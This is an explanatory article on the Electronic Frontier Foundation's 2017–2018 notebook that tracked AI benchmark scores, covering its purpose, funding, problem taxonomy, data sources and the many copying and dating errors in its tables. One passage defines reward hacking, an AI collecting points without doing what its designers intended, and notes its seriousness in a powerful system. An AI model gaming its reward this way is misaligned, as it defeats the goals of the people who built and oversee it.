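# The EFF AI Progress Measurement Project, 2017 to 2018

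## What was the EFF AI Progress Measurement project?

The AI Progress Measurement project was an attempt by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, to collect AI systems' scores on research tests in one public document and plot them over time. EFF launched it as a pilot on 20 June 2017. The main document was a web page, Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), which combined explanatory text, graphs, tables and the code that drew them. It covered subjects including chess, Atari games, image recognition, translation and reading comprehension, with further headings for topics such as privacy and fairness. Updates ended within the year, and EFF now keeps the page online for historical interest.

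EFF, founded in 1990, employs activists, lawyers and technologists and has tens of thousands of dues-paying members. It usually works on privacy, free expression and the freedom to build new technology, so compiling a table of error rates on image datasets was not an obvious project for it.

### Why a civil liberties group wanted to measure AI

EFF said in its launch post that its interest was mainly in policy, and that it wanted to know which types of AI it should start to engage with "on legal, political, and technical safety fronts". Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, was advancing quickly, and people had started to ask what a world with intelligent computers would look like. EFF asked how much of this was hype and how much was real progress. It wanted to know which problems current techniques had solved well,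 which were close to being solved, and which remained exceptionally hard.

The argument is that if journalists, policy makers and users learn what a technique can do only after someone deploys it, they spend their time reacting to harms they could have anticipated. A record of what systems can do in the laboratory gives them some warning, though how much depends on how long a technique takes to get from a paper to a product.

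Surveillance is the clearest case. EFF submitted written evidence, *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, to a committee of the British House of Lords in September 2017. In it, Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017) pointed out that a state once needed many people to watch everybody, citing East Germany's ratio of one informant to every 6.5 citizens. Software that can analyse what existing surveillance equipment collects removes most of that labour. How soon it does so depends partly on how well programs recognise images and speech, and researchers publish scores for both.

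Research scores are much less closely linked to unfair automated decisions. Eckersley and colleagues described a system that has to predict how far a person will go in education without information on their intelligence or persistence. It may learn to rely on postal codes instead, and so underrate able and hard-working people who live in poorer areas. They conceded in a footnote that, to their knowledge, the well-demonstrated problems of this kind came from comparatively simple statistical models, not from complex neural networks (the layered learning programs behind most of the recent advances). EFF would therefore have learned little about the harm it considered most urgent from a chart of the best new research systems, though the notebook was more useful for problems that had not yet arisen.

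EFF held that nearer problems needed attention in the short term, whether human-level AI was imminent or far off. On its general page about AI, it asked what rules should constrain intelligence agencies' use of machine learning, who is responsible when an algorithm makes a wrong decision in a matter like sentencing, and how to prevent racially biased results. The long-term prospect was relevant to present policy in one area, computer security. Eckersley and colleagues argued that highly transformative AI would make insecure computers far more dangerous, and that even the possibility of it was a reason for governments to fund secure computing and defensive cybersecurity immediately.

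### Benchmarks, and why nobody had the whole picture

A benchmark is a fixed test that lets researchers compare systems from different teams. It usually consists of a dataset, a rule for scoring answers, and a convention about which data a system may learn from and which is held back for the test. CIFAR-10, for instance, is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs. The score is the percentage of unseen photographs that a system puts in the right category.

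The "state of the art" on a benchmark is the best score anybody has published so far. The term only describes how a score ranks against others. On a hard test the best score may still be poor, and a system that holds the state of the art on one test can be useless at anything else.

The state of the art was harder to find than one might expect. In the notebook's September 2017 build (the stored copy whose latest result is from that month), Eckersley and Nasser listed 55 results on CIFAR-10, dated July 2011 to July 2017. The best, 96.53% correct, came from a February 2015 paper. No later entry beat it, including a much more elaborate system from February 2017 that reached 96.35%. Somebody who read only the 2017 paper would have had to rely on the comparisons its authors chose to print. Even the notebook's table could show only the best score among the papers its compilers had found.

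Results were scattered because researchers normally publish a new score first in a paper, in a table comparing their own system with a few rivals, and no institution was responsible for collecting those tables in one place. Some fields had an annual contest with official results, such as the ImageNet contest for image recognition, which ran from 2010 to 2017. In others, an enthusiast kept a website for a single subfield, such as machine vision or computer chess. Review articles and blog posts covered results only up to the time they were written. EFF took data from all of these sources and searched the research literature where they had gaps.

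EFF also wanted to cover problems that had no benchmark. According to the launch post, many problems in AI were still so hard that there were no good datasets for tracking them. A collection of only existing benchmarks would leave those problems out, and readers could easily mistake progress on what researchers happened to measure for progress in AI generally.

### A notebook on GitHub

Eckersley and Nasser used a Jupyter Notebook, a document that combines text with working code and shows the code's output, such as a graph, directly beneath the code. They put it on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to one another's work. This suited a collection they expected to grow. Each score is a single entry in the code, recorded with the system, date and paper. When somebody adds an entry and reruns the notebook, the code redraws the graph.

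To contribute, an outsider would copy the project, add the new scores, and send the changes back as a "pull request", GitHub's term for a proposal that the owners can accept or refuse. In the README, the project's introductory file, Eckersley and Nasser wrote that they had considered other ways to present the data and had chosen the notebook as the most accessible for the time being. They also supplied the data as a separate file in JSON, a plain format that other programs read easily, so that people could build their own charts. They suggested using the notebook to follow a subfield or the whole of AI, report new results, look for problems that needed a benchmark, or supply data for other people's analyses.

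Journalists and policy makers could read the project's notebook, but few of them could have corrected it. A contributor had to install Jupyter, Git and half a dozen code libraries, then set up a filter to keep two people's edits from conflicting. Microsoft ran a service that let people edit the notebook without installing anything, but it garbled some characters. The preprint server arXiv, where many AI papers first appear, also seemed to block requests from Microsoft's machines, so the code could not fetch the details of papers automatically. None of this would have troubled machine learning researchers much, and they were the people whose results EFF wanted.

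Eckersley and Nasser were counting on that outside labour. They explained in their README that datasets were missing because "there are a tiny number of us and this is a large task", and they invited readers to add the data. They hoped the notebook would grow beyond EFF into a self-sustaining community effort backed by a coalition of organisations.

### The people and the money

Eckersley, the senior figure, held a doctorate in computer science and law from the University of Melbourne and spent many years as EFF's chief computer scientist. He also helped create Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections, and Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that blocks trackers. He later listed measuring progress in AI as a whole among the interests on his homepage, along with policy on self-driving vehicles, military AI and predicting reoffending.

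Nasser, also at EFF, was the other original author. The README credited Gennie Gebhart of EFF and Owain Evans as contributors, and Yann Bayle and Dustin Schwenk had joined them by the September 2017 build. Eckersley and Nasser thanked another 24 people for conversations, suggestions and corrections, including Miles Brundage, Katja Grace, Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Dario Amodei, who was then a researcher at the AI laboratory OpenAI. The pair singled out their discussions with people at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied long-term risks to humanity.

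Eckersley and Nasser acknowledged funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff had talked with Eckersley about AI two years before the launch. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015) covers government surveillance, autonomous weapons, brain emulation and the risks of artificial general intelligence.

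A grant followed in November 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016), EFF was to receive $199,000 for "preliminary work on policy-relevant questions related to progress in artificial intelligence", which Eckersley would lead. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and said it backed Eckersley because of his background in technology policy and advocacy. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, describes the purpose more broadly in its own record, *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts*, as supporting work on AI led by Eckersley.

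Neither funder mentioned a notebook. The date, the subject and the acknowledgement make it very likely that this grant paid for the work, but the $199,000 may not all have gone to the notebook, because the grant's stated purpose would also have covered Eckersley's other work on AI policy.

### What Eckersley and Nasser left out

Eckersley and Nasser wanted to compile data for evidence-based conversations about particular areas of AI. They wrote in the README that they did not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would happen, and that the project was not meant to find out. AGI means a system that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do, rather than one task such as playing chess or labeling photographs.

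I think that is the right answer for this kind of data.

Scores on separate tests cannot be combined to predict when general intelligence will arrive, because there is no agreed way to convert a percentage on CIFAR-10 and a chess rating into a distance from it. EFF came closer to a forecast a few months later, when Eckersley and colleagues told the House of Lords committee that the notebook's data showed rapid advances on a very wide range of problems, and that there was "some possibility of drastically transformative AI technologies emerging in the next 10-30 years". The collected scores directly support the first claim, but the second is a judgement, and Eckersley and colleagues stressed that the pace of progress over such periods was highly uncertain.

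Eckersley and Nasser also did not track the speed or efficiency of training, meaning how much computing time a system needs to reach its score. They said they would love to and asked for volunteers. Without this data, a score that rose because a team used ten times the computing power looks the same on the graphs as one that rose because of a better method. The notebook does separate results by the amount of training data in places. For bAbI, a set of simple reading questions from Facebook, it has separate curves for systems that learned from 1,000 and from 10,000 examples per task.

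### How the press and readers received it

The trade press was friendly and stayed close to the announcement. Two days after the launch, Davis (2017), in *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*, told the business readers of InformationWeek about "a bit of a reality check". She quoted the launch post, which she attributed to Eckersley and Gebhart, and relayed EFF's request for help. She presented the project as a response to business interest in AI, which was not the reason EFF gave. InfoQ's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Measuring Progress of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published in July for software developers, described the policy motive more accurately and explained how to contribute. Neither Davis nor InfoQ tested any of the scores.

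Readers on Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers, were less impressed. Eckersley had announced the project there in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, and much of the discussion was about whether the systems counted as AI. One commenter dismissed the excitement as another cycle that would pass once investors had made some money. Another quoted Alan Turing's imaginary conversation with a machine about a Shakespeare sonnet, and wanted to hear about progress when a chatbot could do that.

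A more specific objection was that computers do well only where the rules are clear. Someone from the project replied with the notebook's data on Atari games, reading comprehension and questions about pictures, where the rules either do not exist or are hard to discover. The data met that objection but could not settle the argument about Turing's conversation, because a system could score high on those tests and still be completely unable to talk about sonnets.

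The most favorable notice came in 2018, when *Progress in AI*, on the data science blog Data Skeptic, recommended the notebook as the dataset to use for forecasting trends in AI. The notebook's makers had been careful not to promise that it could be used this way. The blog judged the coverage most mature in games, vision, and written and spoken language, and was surprised that music had its own category. The category may be there because Yann Bayle was one of the outside contributors who answered EFF's call. Its entry tests whether software can pick out instrumental tracks, using a database from a 2017 paper by Bayle and colleagues.

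## How did the notebook divide AI into problems, metrics and measurements?

Bayle's music entry is about as simple as an entry in the notebook can be. It has a problem (picking out instrumental tracks), a metric (a program's precision on one database) and measurements (the scores of individual programs). Eckersley and Nasser arranged the rest of AI the same way, then tried to nest the problems inside one another. On launch day Eckersley called the result a "taxonomy of subproblems".

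### The data model

The notebook defines a problem as the ability to learn an important category of task. These categories vary widely in size, from "Vision" to detecting pedestrians. A problem does not need a metric. Eckersley and Nasser expected to list some problems without metrics and propose some later, and 34 problems in the September 2017 build had none.

In the notebook, a subproblem is either a simpler case of a larger problem, as Atari games are of video games in general, or a precondition for it, as understanding a language is for speaking it. The notebook uses the same kind of link for both, but the difference matters when judging progress from the tree of problems. Nobody can solve the larger problem without solving its preconditions, but a team can solve a simpler case with a method that doesn't help with the larger one.

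A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a score on a test dataset. Each metric has its own scale, because researchers do not all report results in the same units. A higher score is better on CIFAR-10, but results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are error percentages, so lower is better.

A measurement is the score that one version of one algorithm got on one metric at one date, so a single paper can supply several. An April 2017 paper on evolving image classifiers supplied scores of 94.6% on CIFAR-10 for a single network, 95.6% on CIFAR-10 for an ensemble of networks, and 77.0% on CIFAR-100, a harder test with a hundred categories. In the README, Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to prioritize results that were at or near the best of their date, but they also welcomed weaker ones that gave a sense of the field, so the number of measurements is not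 the number of records broken.

The notebook records scores under metrics and has no separate entry for each system. This makes it easy to see how well systems do a given task, but hard to see what else a particular system can do. That was a reasonable choice in 2017, since most of the systems in the tables did one job.

### Why the training data is part of the definition

Eckersley and Nasser ideally wanted each metric to specify both the task software can learn (X) and the kind of training data it learns from (Y). X is usually the interesting part, but they added that Y is sometimes interesting too.

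The two versions of bAbI are the best illustration, because they have the same twenty kinds of question and differ only in the number of training examples for each kind, 10,000 or 1,000. A system called QRN answered 99.7% of the questions correctly with the larger set and 90.1% with the smaller. Another, DMN+, fell from 97.2% to 66.8%, though the lower figure calls for some caution because it comes from the paper that introduced QRN, a rival system. A third, MemN2N, fell only from 93.4% to 86.1%, so it was behind DMN+ with the larger set and far ahead of it with the smaller. The notebook counted the 10,000-example version as solved and the 1,000-example version as unsolved.

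The first entry in the 10,000-example table is for a system that learned from only 1,000 examples but had "strong supervision", meaning that labels in the training data also marked which sentences contained the answer. It scored 93.3%. Neither of the two tables quite fit this system, because its training data differed in more than amount.

Chess has the same structure. One problem in the notebook is playing abstract games "with extensive hints", and its chess metric counts as solved. Another is learning the rules of such games from examples, and its separate chess metric does not count as solved. A single entry for chess would hide how much easier the task is for a program that gets the rules and a good deal of strategic advice from its programmers than for one that has to work out from old games how a knight moves.

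Most of the metrics do not follow the ideal form. They are named only after datasets, which leaves Y to whatever convention researchers had for that dataset. A few are not measures. For example, the only metric for training systems on private data is "Federated Learning", a technique, and the entry records only that the technique exists.

### One branch from top to bottom

The top problem in the vision branch, "Vision", has no test of its own. Its two direct subproblems are recognising events in videos and image classification. Image classification means identifying the objects in a picture, and Eckersley and Nasser thought it was probably the simplest problem in vision.

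Image classification has nine metrics. One is "Imagenet Image Recognition", which tracks the results of the annual ImageNet contest and has nine measurements, from August 2010 to July 2017. The last measurement includes a date (21 July 2017), an algorithm (SE-ResNet152 / WMW), an error (0.02251), and a source (the contest's official results for that year). The system got about 2.25% of the test pictures wrong under the contest's scoring rules.

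The 2.25% is one score on one of nine tests of image classification, which is only one part of vision. The notebook tracks the status of a problem separately from the status of its metrics. In the September 2017 build, four vision metrics counted as solved, but no vision problem did.

### The tags that compare machines with people

The tree puts each problem in one place, but many problems belong in several, so Eckersley and Nasser added tags that cut across the branches, such as "vision", "language" and "world-modelling". Pedestrian detection, for example, is a kind of image classification in the tree but also has the tag "safety" because self-driving cars depend on it.

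Three of the tags compare a problem with human ability, which Eckersley and Nasser admitted was a very arbitrary but familiar standard. The tag "agi" means "most capable humans can do this, so AGIs can do this". The tag "super" is for what the very best people, or human organisations, can do, and "verysuper" is for what neither can do at present.

The wording of the "agi" tag is ambiguous, since "most capable humans" could mean the majority of able people or the few ablest. The first reading must be right, because "super" already covers the ablest. Comments in the code of *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) support this reading. Eckersley and Nasser gave learning ethics the tag because most people pick up ethics from the community around them. They also gave it to safe exploration, which means learning that an act is catastrophic without trying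 it, and noted that most people acquire this ability between childhood and adolescence.

The problem of avoiding reward hacking did not get the "agi" tag. A system hacks its reward when it finds a way to collect points without doing what its designers wanted. Eckersley and Nasser reasoned that people are only partly resistant to this, and gave addiction and self-deception as examples. Their reasoning is consistent, but it makes the tag a poor guide to what matters about AGI. Someone who searched for the tag would find Atari games but miss reward hacking, which could be a very serious problem in a powerful general system.

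The tag also covers tasks of very unequal difficulty. Playing Pong and learning right from wrong both have it. Translation has it too, though most able people cannot translate between English and German, let alone between English and Romanian as well. The tag is missing, apparently by oversight, from the problem closest to general intelligence, which is to build a system that solves a wide range of diverse problems. The notebook's text gives humans as the example of this generality.

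Only two problems have the tag "super". Eckersley and Nasser described some of the problems in their science section as "superintelligent" because only a tiny fraction of people can read technical papers. The word is an odd choice, since thousands of scientists read such papers every working day. No problem has the tag "verysuper", though a few seem to qualify. One is knowing how to build general AI agents that behave as expected, which no person or organisation could do in 2017. This problem also fits the data model badly, because it describes something engineers would have to know rather than a task that software would learn.

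### How much the notebook contained

The September 2017 build has 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements, and fewer than half of the metrics count as solved. The table gives the number of problems and metrics under each tag. A problem can have several tags, and its metrics count under each of them, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

| Tag | Problems | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
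| agi | 27 | 112 |
| world-modelling | 13 | 82 |
| language | 12 | 41 |
| safety | 11 | 5 |
| vision | 6 | 27 |
| abstract-games | 5 | 5 |
| realtime-games | 2 | 58 |
| communication | 2 | 1 |
| math | 2 | 1 |
| super | 2 | 1 |
| security | 2 | 0 |
| qa | 1 | 5 |
| science | 1 | 5 |
| unsafe | 1 | 0 |
| languge | 1 | 0 |

All 58 metrics under "realtime-games" are for Atari games, and they belong to a single problem, "Simple video games". They make up 43% of all the metrics in the notebook and just over half of those under "agi". The share of "agi" metrics that had been solved therefore mostly reflected progress on Atari games, rather than how near general intelligence was.

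The safety row, with eleven problems and five metrics, is misleading in a different way, because all five metrics are pedestrian detection datasets for a single problem. The other ten problems, which include resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and avoiding harmful side effects, have no metrics.

At least a dozen problems, including both privacy problems, have no tag and so do not appear in the table. Strangely, the EFF project had a tag for mathematics but none for privacy, which is probably what EFF is best known for.

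EFF's launch post gave no totals, so the earliest available figures come from a build Eckersley and Nasser made at least a month later. The latest figures come from a copy of the archived page, *AI Progress Measurement (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), which includes a result dated 10 February 2018.

| Version | Problems | Metrics | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between late July and September 2017 | 57 | 129 | 1,636 |
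| September 2017 build | 58 | 134 | 1,702 |
| Archived page | 58 | 135 | 1,745 |

The taxonomy hardly changed over this period. The only new problem was answering school science exam questions, which accounted for all five new metrics in the September build. The later changes were two more translation datasets and the removal of a duplicate. In the README, Eckersley and Nasser had invited readers to propose important problems missing from the taxonomy, but any proposals readers made after July added very little to the notebook.

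### Where the tree strained

The duplicate was Pitfall, an Atari game. In September, Eckersley and Nasser listed it as both "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", probably because two sources spelled the title differently and the code treated each spelling as a new metric. The game's scores could then be split between two incomplete graphs, and one unsolved game counted as two.

The archived page still has the other faults. Card2Code is a DeepMind dataset that pairs cards from two card games, Magic: The Gathering and Hearthstone, with the code that implements each card's rules. It appears under a problem called "Writing software from specifications", and again, as a separate metric for each game, under "Write computer programs from specifications". These are plainly the same problem. The second is placed more carefully, under technical problems that are vague or under-constrained, and it has the accuracy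 metrics, so the first is most likely left over from an earlier draft.

The last row of the table above comes from a typing error. Somebody tagged one problem "languge" instead of "language", and because the code accepts any word as a tag, it created a new category containing only that problem. The count for "language" is presumably one too low, and anyone who downloaded the data and filtered it by that tag would have missed the problem.

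These are clerical mistakes, and they barely affect the totals. StarCraft is a harder case, because it is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time, and they need no language to win. The notebook puts it under games that require understanding and speaking a language, a category that is itself under games that require inventing a new language. Eckersley and Nasser imagined a "ladder of games" that rose from simple arcade games to ones that demand sophisticated language and reasoning, and StarCraft clearly belonged above Atari. But the only categories they had created above Atari were about language, and the notebook had none for the things that make StarCraft hard, such as long-term planning and hidden information.

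Image comprehension, which means answering questions about a picture, is similarly misplaced. It appears as a subproblem of image classification, as though it were a simpler case or a precondition. Classification should have been the subproblem, since Eckersley and Nasser themselves write that comprehending an image involves more than recognising what is in it.

### A tree or a list

A flat list of benchmarks would have avoided nearly all of this. Nobody would have had to decide whether StarCraft is a language game, and volunteers could have added datasets without first agreeing on how the parts of intelligence fit together. Much of the notebook is close to a flat list anyway, since 13 of the 22 top-level problems in the September build have no subproblems. The headings in the text, of which Data Skeptic counted 11, are a second scheme that does not match the tree. For example, pedestrian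 detection is under safety in the headings but under vision in the tree.

The tree also reflected guesses about how research would go. Eckersley and Nasser recognised that reading scientific papers was related to general reading, but put them on separate branches because they expected the technical tasks to "certainly be solved with separate efforts". That view was reasonable in 2017 but turned out to be wrong, since later large language models handled both kinds of reading with one system.

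EFF also wanted to follow problems that had no benchmark, which a list of benchmarks cannot include. The tree placed them next to the problems that researchers could already measure. EFF was trying to work out which parts of AI it should worry about, so the tree was probably worth having even though it misplaced StarCraft. However, a flat list of tagged benchmarks and a second list of unmeasured problems would have served most of the same purpose, with much less to argue about.

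## Where did the results come from, and how reliable were they?

Almost every score in the notebook had already appeared elsewhere. Eckersley and Nasser found the scores, copied them, and gave each one a date and a source. Mistakes were possible at every step, and the tables are detailed enough to show where quite a few occurred.

### The collections EFF built on

On the archived page, Eckersley and Nasser credit eight existing collections. Five of them cover a single field:

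- Rodrigo Benenson's website "Are we there yet?" gathers published results on machine vision datasets.
- The Swedish Computer Chess Association keeps a history of how well chess programs have played.
- Qi Wu and colleagues surveyed the methods and datasets for visual question answering, in which a program answers questions about a picture.
- Eric Yuan compared the datasets that researchers use to test reading comprehension.
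- Gabriel Synnaeve's "WER are We" collects speech recognition scores. WER stands for word error rate, which is roughly the percentage of words that a program gets wrong.

The other three are broader. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage collected measurements of AI progress, Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* covers AI performance generally, and Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covers improvements in algorithms.

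The credits appear under the words "Inspired by and merging data from", so a collection on the list may not have supplied any scores. Each row in the tables normally cites a research paper, not the collection in which EFF found it, so the notebook doesn't show which scores, if any, came through Clark and Brundage, Constantin or Grace. The survey by Wu and colleagues may have supplied names of datasets more than results, since six of the twelve image comprehension metrics in the September 2017 build have no table of scores.

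The chess ratings are easier to trace. Thirty-two of the 38 are year-end figures from the Swedish association, though the source given in the table is Wikipedia's article about the association. The rating for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, comes from Quora, a website where anyone can answer a question.

### The speech data

The README doesn't credit Synnaeve's list, but most of the speech data very probably came from it. According to SourcePulse's *wer_are_we by syhw*, an entry in a directory of software projects, the list tracks error rates on LibriSpeech, WSJ, Hub5'00, Fisher, TED-LIUM, CHiME6 and TIMIT. The notebook's speech metrics have nearly the same names, apart from TED-LIUM, and its code loads speech scores from a file called "wer".

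The dates are better evidence of where the speech scores came from. The Eckersley and Nasser tables have 28 scores for the main speech metric, the error rate on a set of recorded telephone conversations called Switchboard, and 37 scores across nine smaller speech metrics. All 37 are dated the 23rd of a month, as are 13 of the 28 on Switchboard. Researchers don't publish only on the 23rd, so presumably Synnaeve's list gave just a month and a year, and a program filled in the day. If so, 50 of the 65 speech scores came from that list, and someone at EFF entered the other 15, all on Switchboard, separately.

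### Scrapers, typing and pull requests

A scraper is a program that copies results from a web page or a paper's table into a dataset. Eckersley and Nasser wrote one for Benenson's site and then edited its output by hand. That let them fix the program's errors, but anyone who reran it for newer results would have had to redo the corrections or merge them in.

The program also skipped a batch of results on Pascal VOC, a set of object detection tests. It listed five scores on Leeds Sport Poses, a test of identifying people's poses in photographs, under the heading "not yet imported". These scores run from 55.6% in 2009 to 69.2% in 2013. The notebook has a metric for Leeds Sport Poses but no table of the scores.

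For Atari games, the scraper worked on text that someone had copied from a table in a PDF, splitting it into games and scores. One paper can report results on dozens of games, so this saved a lot of typing, but a single wrong date or citation could spread to dozens of tables.

People typed in most of the rest, and outsiders could send additions as pull requests. By September 2017 this was easier than it sounded in the README, because each table of results had a link that opened GitHub's online editor, so a researcher could add a score without installing any of the software.

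Staff at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence reported scores for their own system, Aristo, on school science exams in a pull request. Aristo correctly answered 61.3% of the elementary multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. Eckersley and Nasser were careful to write that the staff "claim" these results as the state of the art. Self-reporting was the only way a project this small could cover so many fields, but it made the numbers depend on people with an interest in them.

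### How a score got its date

Eckersley and Nasser preferred results near the best of their time. They also had rules for dating results, because a paper on arXiv can go through several versions. If every version had the same score, contributors were supposed to use the date of the first. If a later version improved the score, they were supposed to keep the original score and date, or enter each version separately if each was interesting or close to the best at the time.

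The rules matter because wrong dates distort a graph of progress. If a paper appeared in January with a score of 80% and a November revision raised it to 90%, recording 90% under January would place that result ten months too early.

Eckersley and Nasser admitted in the README, "We didn't check this carefully for our first ~100 measurement data points :(". They asked contributors who had checked a paper to link to the exact version, so that a link without a version number would mean the entry still needed checking. This was sensible, but the tables display only the paper's title, so a reader has to inspect the link to find out whether anyone has checked the entry.

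One hundred entries is about 6% of the total in the September build, but even one such mistake could make a table misleading. The Hutter Prize table, which records how many bits per character a program needs to encode English text (lower is better), probably contains an example. A paper called *Recurrent Highway Networks* appears there three times, with 1.32 in July 2016, 1.42 in August 2016 and 1.27 in March 2017. It would be strange to report a worse score a month after a better one, so somebody probably took the 1.32 from a later revision and gave it the first version's date.

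With that row included, the best score drops from 1.47 to 1.32 in July 2016 and then hardly moves until the following March. Without it, the score falls to 1.42 in August and reaches 1.32 in September through a different system, which would then get credit for the biggest improvement of the year.

Other dates are approximate. According to the README, a table converts the name of a conference or journal into a date, and the code seems to have used 1 July when it had only the year. Of the 50 results on MNIST, the handwritten digits dataset, 24 have that date. One paper appears twice in the results for STL-10, another image dataset, with 61.0% dated 1 July 2012 and 56.5% dated 3 December 2012. Approximate dates matter little on a graph that covers fifteen years, but they can't show which of two results from the same summer came first.

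The music table has a worse problem. Bayle and colleagues introduced its database, SATIN, in 2017, but the table dates one score to October 2013 and two more to September 2014. These must be the dates of the methods, which were tested on SATIN later. The graph therefore shows precision rising from 17.3% in 2013 to 29.8% in 2014 and 82.5% in 2017, even though all four methods were tested at about the same time.

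### Who reported a score, and who invented the method

Researchers often test other people's methods alongside their own, so the paper that reports a score may not be the one that introduced the method. In such cases, the notebook lists the paper that reports the score, followed in brackets by "algorithm from" and the paper that introduced the method.

For example, DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, scored 3,069 points on the game Alien in its own paper, from February 2015. In a September 2015 paper about a newer method, Double Q-learning, DQN's scores were 1,620 and 634 under different test conditions. Without the label, a reader could easily mistake these lower scores for the newer method's. The label also shows that a score is second-hand, which matters when it comes from a paper promoting a rival method.

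Contributors did not use the "algorithm from" label consistently. In the table for MCTest, a test of reading comprehension, a system called "Wang-et-al" is dated July 2015, but its source is a rival's paper whose own result is dated March 2016. The entry has no label to explain the gap. On bAbI, the notebook credits the DMN+ system to a paper about neural Turing machines. This looks wrong, because DMN stands for "dynamic memory network", a different design.

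The Atari tables have a larger problem. The system "Prior+Duel" combines two techniques, prioritised replay and duelling networks. The notebook takes some of the system's scores from the duelling networks paper and dates them 5 April 2016. It attributes the others to the Double Q-learning paper and dates them 8 December 2015, about a month before the notebook's first scores for prioritised replay alone.

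A combination is unlikely to have been published before one of its parts. Both sets of scores probably came from the same paper, and somebody attached the wrong source to one of them. The December entry raises the best score on the game Asterix from 28,188 to 364,200, so the notebook's date for the biggest advance on that game may be four months too early.

### Errors and oddities

The rows themselves are enough to settle some of the other doubtful entries. For the rest, only the original papers could.

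The score of 12.6% appears four times in the Switchboard table. Two of those rows are duplicates for Deep Speech, a speech recognition system from December 2014. One is labelled "Deep Speech + FSH" and dated 7 December, while the other describes the system's design at length and is dated 23 December, but both cite the same paper. The date of the second row suggests that EFF already had the result when it merged Synnaeve's list. The other two rows are the same kind of duplicate, for a method from August 2013. Neither system had the best score at its date, so the duplicates inflate the number of measurements but do not change the record of best scores.

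Another fault in the longer Deep Speech row is a remark that the error rate was 25.9% when the system was trained only on Switchboard. A separate row for the same paper gives 20%. The remark also appears in the table for a broader test, where the system's main score is 16%. It probably belongs there, and somebody copied it by accident along with the description.

The notebook's results for SQuAD, Stanford's reading test, seem to contain a subtler error. A system called BiDAF is listed with 68.478 for exact answers and 77.971 for F1, which also rewards partly correct answers. Another system, SEDT+BiDAF, is listed five months later with the same two scores. A match on one measure could be chance, and two unrelated systems in the table do share a score of 70.849 for exact answers but have different F1 scores. A match to three decimal places on both measures is very hard to explain except as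 a copying error, though the table doesn't show which system the scores belong to.

The strangest scores, from a July 2012 paper on Atari games, are for SARSA, a standard method of learning by trial and error. On many games, SARSA does about as well as "Best linear", from a paper of the same month. On some it does better, such as Beam Rider, where it scores 1,743 against 929.4, but on a few it seems to do very badly.

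| Game | SARSA | Best linear | Best linear as a multiple of SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 16.2 | 15,820 | 977 |
| Zaxxon | 21.4 | 3,365 | 157 |
| Crazy Climber | 149.8 | 23,411 | 156 |
| Chopper Command | 16.9 | 1,582 | 94 |
| Atlantis | 852.9 | 62,687 | 73 |

These scores are almost certainly not comparable with the others in their tables. They may be in different units, but if so, the units must differ from game to game. Multiplying by 1,000 would give SARSA 16,200 on Battle Zone, slightly more than its rival, but 149,800 on Crazy Climber, more than any other program in the notebook scored before April 2016. The error could be in the 2012 paper, in a later paper that reprinted its numbers, or in EFF's import.

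The SARSA scores don't affect the record of best scores, because Best linear overtakes them five days later. But they could badly mislead anyone who measured growth from the first point on a graph. For example, the best Battle Zone score, 37,150, is about 2,300 times SARSA's but only 2.3 times Best linear's.

Two other entries look odd but are not copying mistakes. The bAbI row marked "1k" appears in the table for systems trained on 10,000 examples. That system had extra labels in its training data, so it fitted neither table, and whoever entered it stated the exception in its name. Its row may be labelled more accurately than DMN's row in the 1,000-example table. DMN has 93.6% there, ahead of every later system and far ahead of its successor, DMN+. Extra labels could explain that score, but DMN's row doesn't mention any.

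The other is in the ImageNet table. Between the 2014 and 2015 contest winners, a row for April 2015 lists an error of 4.58%. It cites a paper called *Deep Image* and has the word "withdrawn" in place of the system's name. Eckersley and Nasser clearly knew the result no longer stood, though they gave no reason in the table.

Keeping the withdrawn result is defensible as history, since people read and responded to it at the time. But a program that looks for the lowest error at each date would not process the wording that marks the result as withdrawn. It would treat the result as the best in the world for eight months, until the 2015 contest winner reached 3.57%, and would date the first error below 5% to April instead of December. A separate field for withdrawn results would have prevented this.

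At least one good score can't be checked because its row has no source. That score is 16.5%, the lowest error on TIMIT, a speech test that measures mistakes in individual sounds.

### The export and the licence

The JSON file follows the structure of the notebook and includes the tags and notes on each problem. Eckersley and Nasser warned that the format was "not yet a stable API", meaning it might change and break programs that relied on it.

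The export also omits the notebook code that defines each metric's scale and keeps only the label from the graph's axis, such as "% correct" or "% error". A person can tell from these labels whether a higher score is better, but a program needs a rule for each label, including ones that are not self-explanatory, such as "Model Entropy".

In the September build, the export worked properly only in Python 2, the older version of the programming language. In Python 3, it would have written a meaningless placeholder instead of the names of a problem's subproblems, losing the links between them. Somebody had fixed this by the time EFF archived the page. The comment on avoiding harmful side effects is still mistyped under "nodes" instead of "notes", so a program that reads the notes will miss it.

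Eckersley and Nasser said much of the notebook was data that nobody can copyright. They released the text written by EFF and its contributors under a Creative Commons licence (Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0), which lets people reuse and adapt it if they give credit and share their adaptations on the same terms. The code is also available under the GNU General Public License, version 2 or later, a common licence for free software. Pictures from datasets and text by other people still belong to their owners.

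Eckersley and Nasser also suggested a citation format and explained how to link to an exact past version on GitHub. Anyone who quotes a figure should link to the version they used, because contributors could change the data at any time.

### What the data can support

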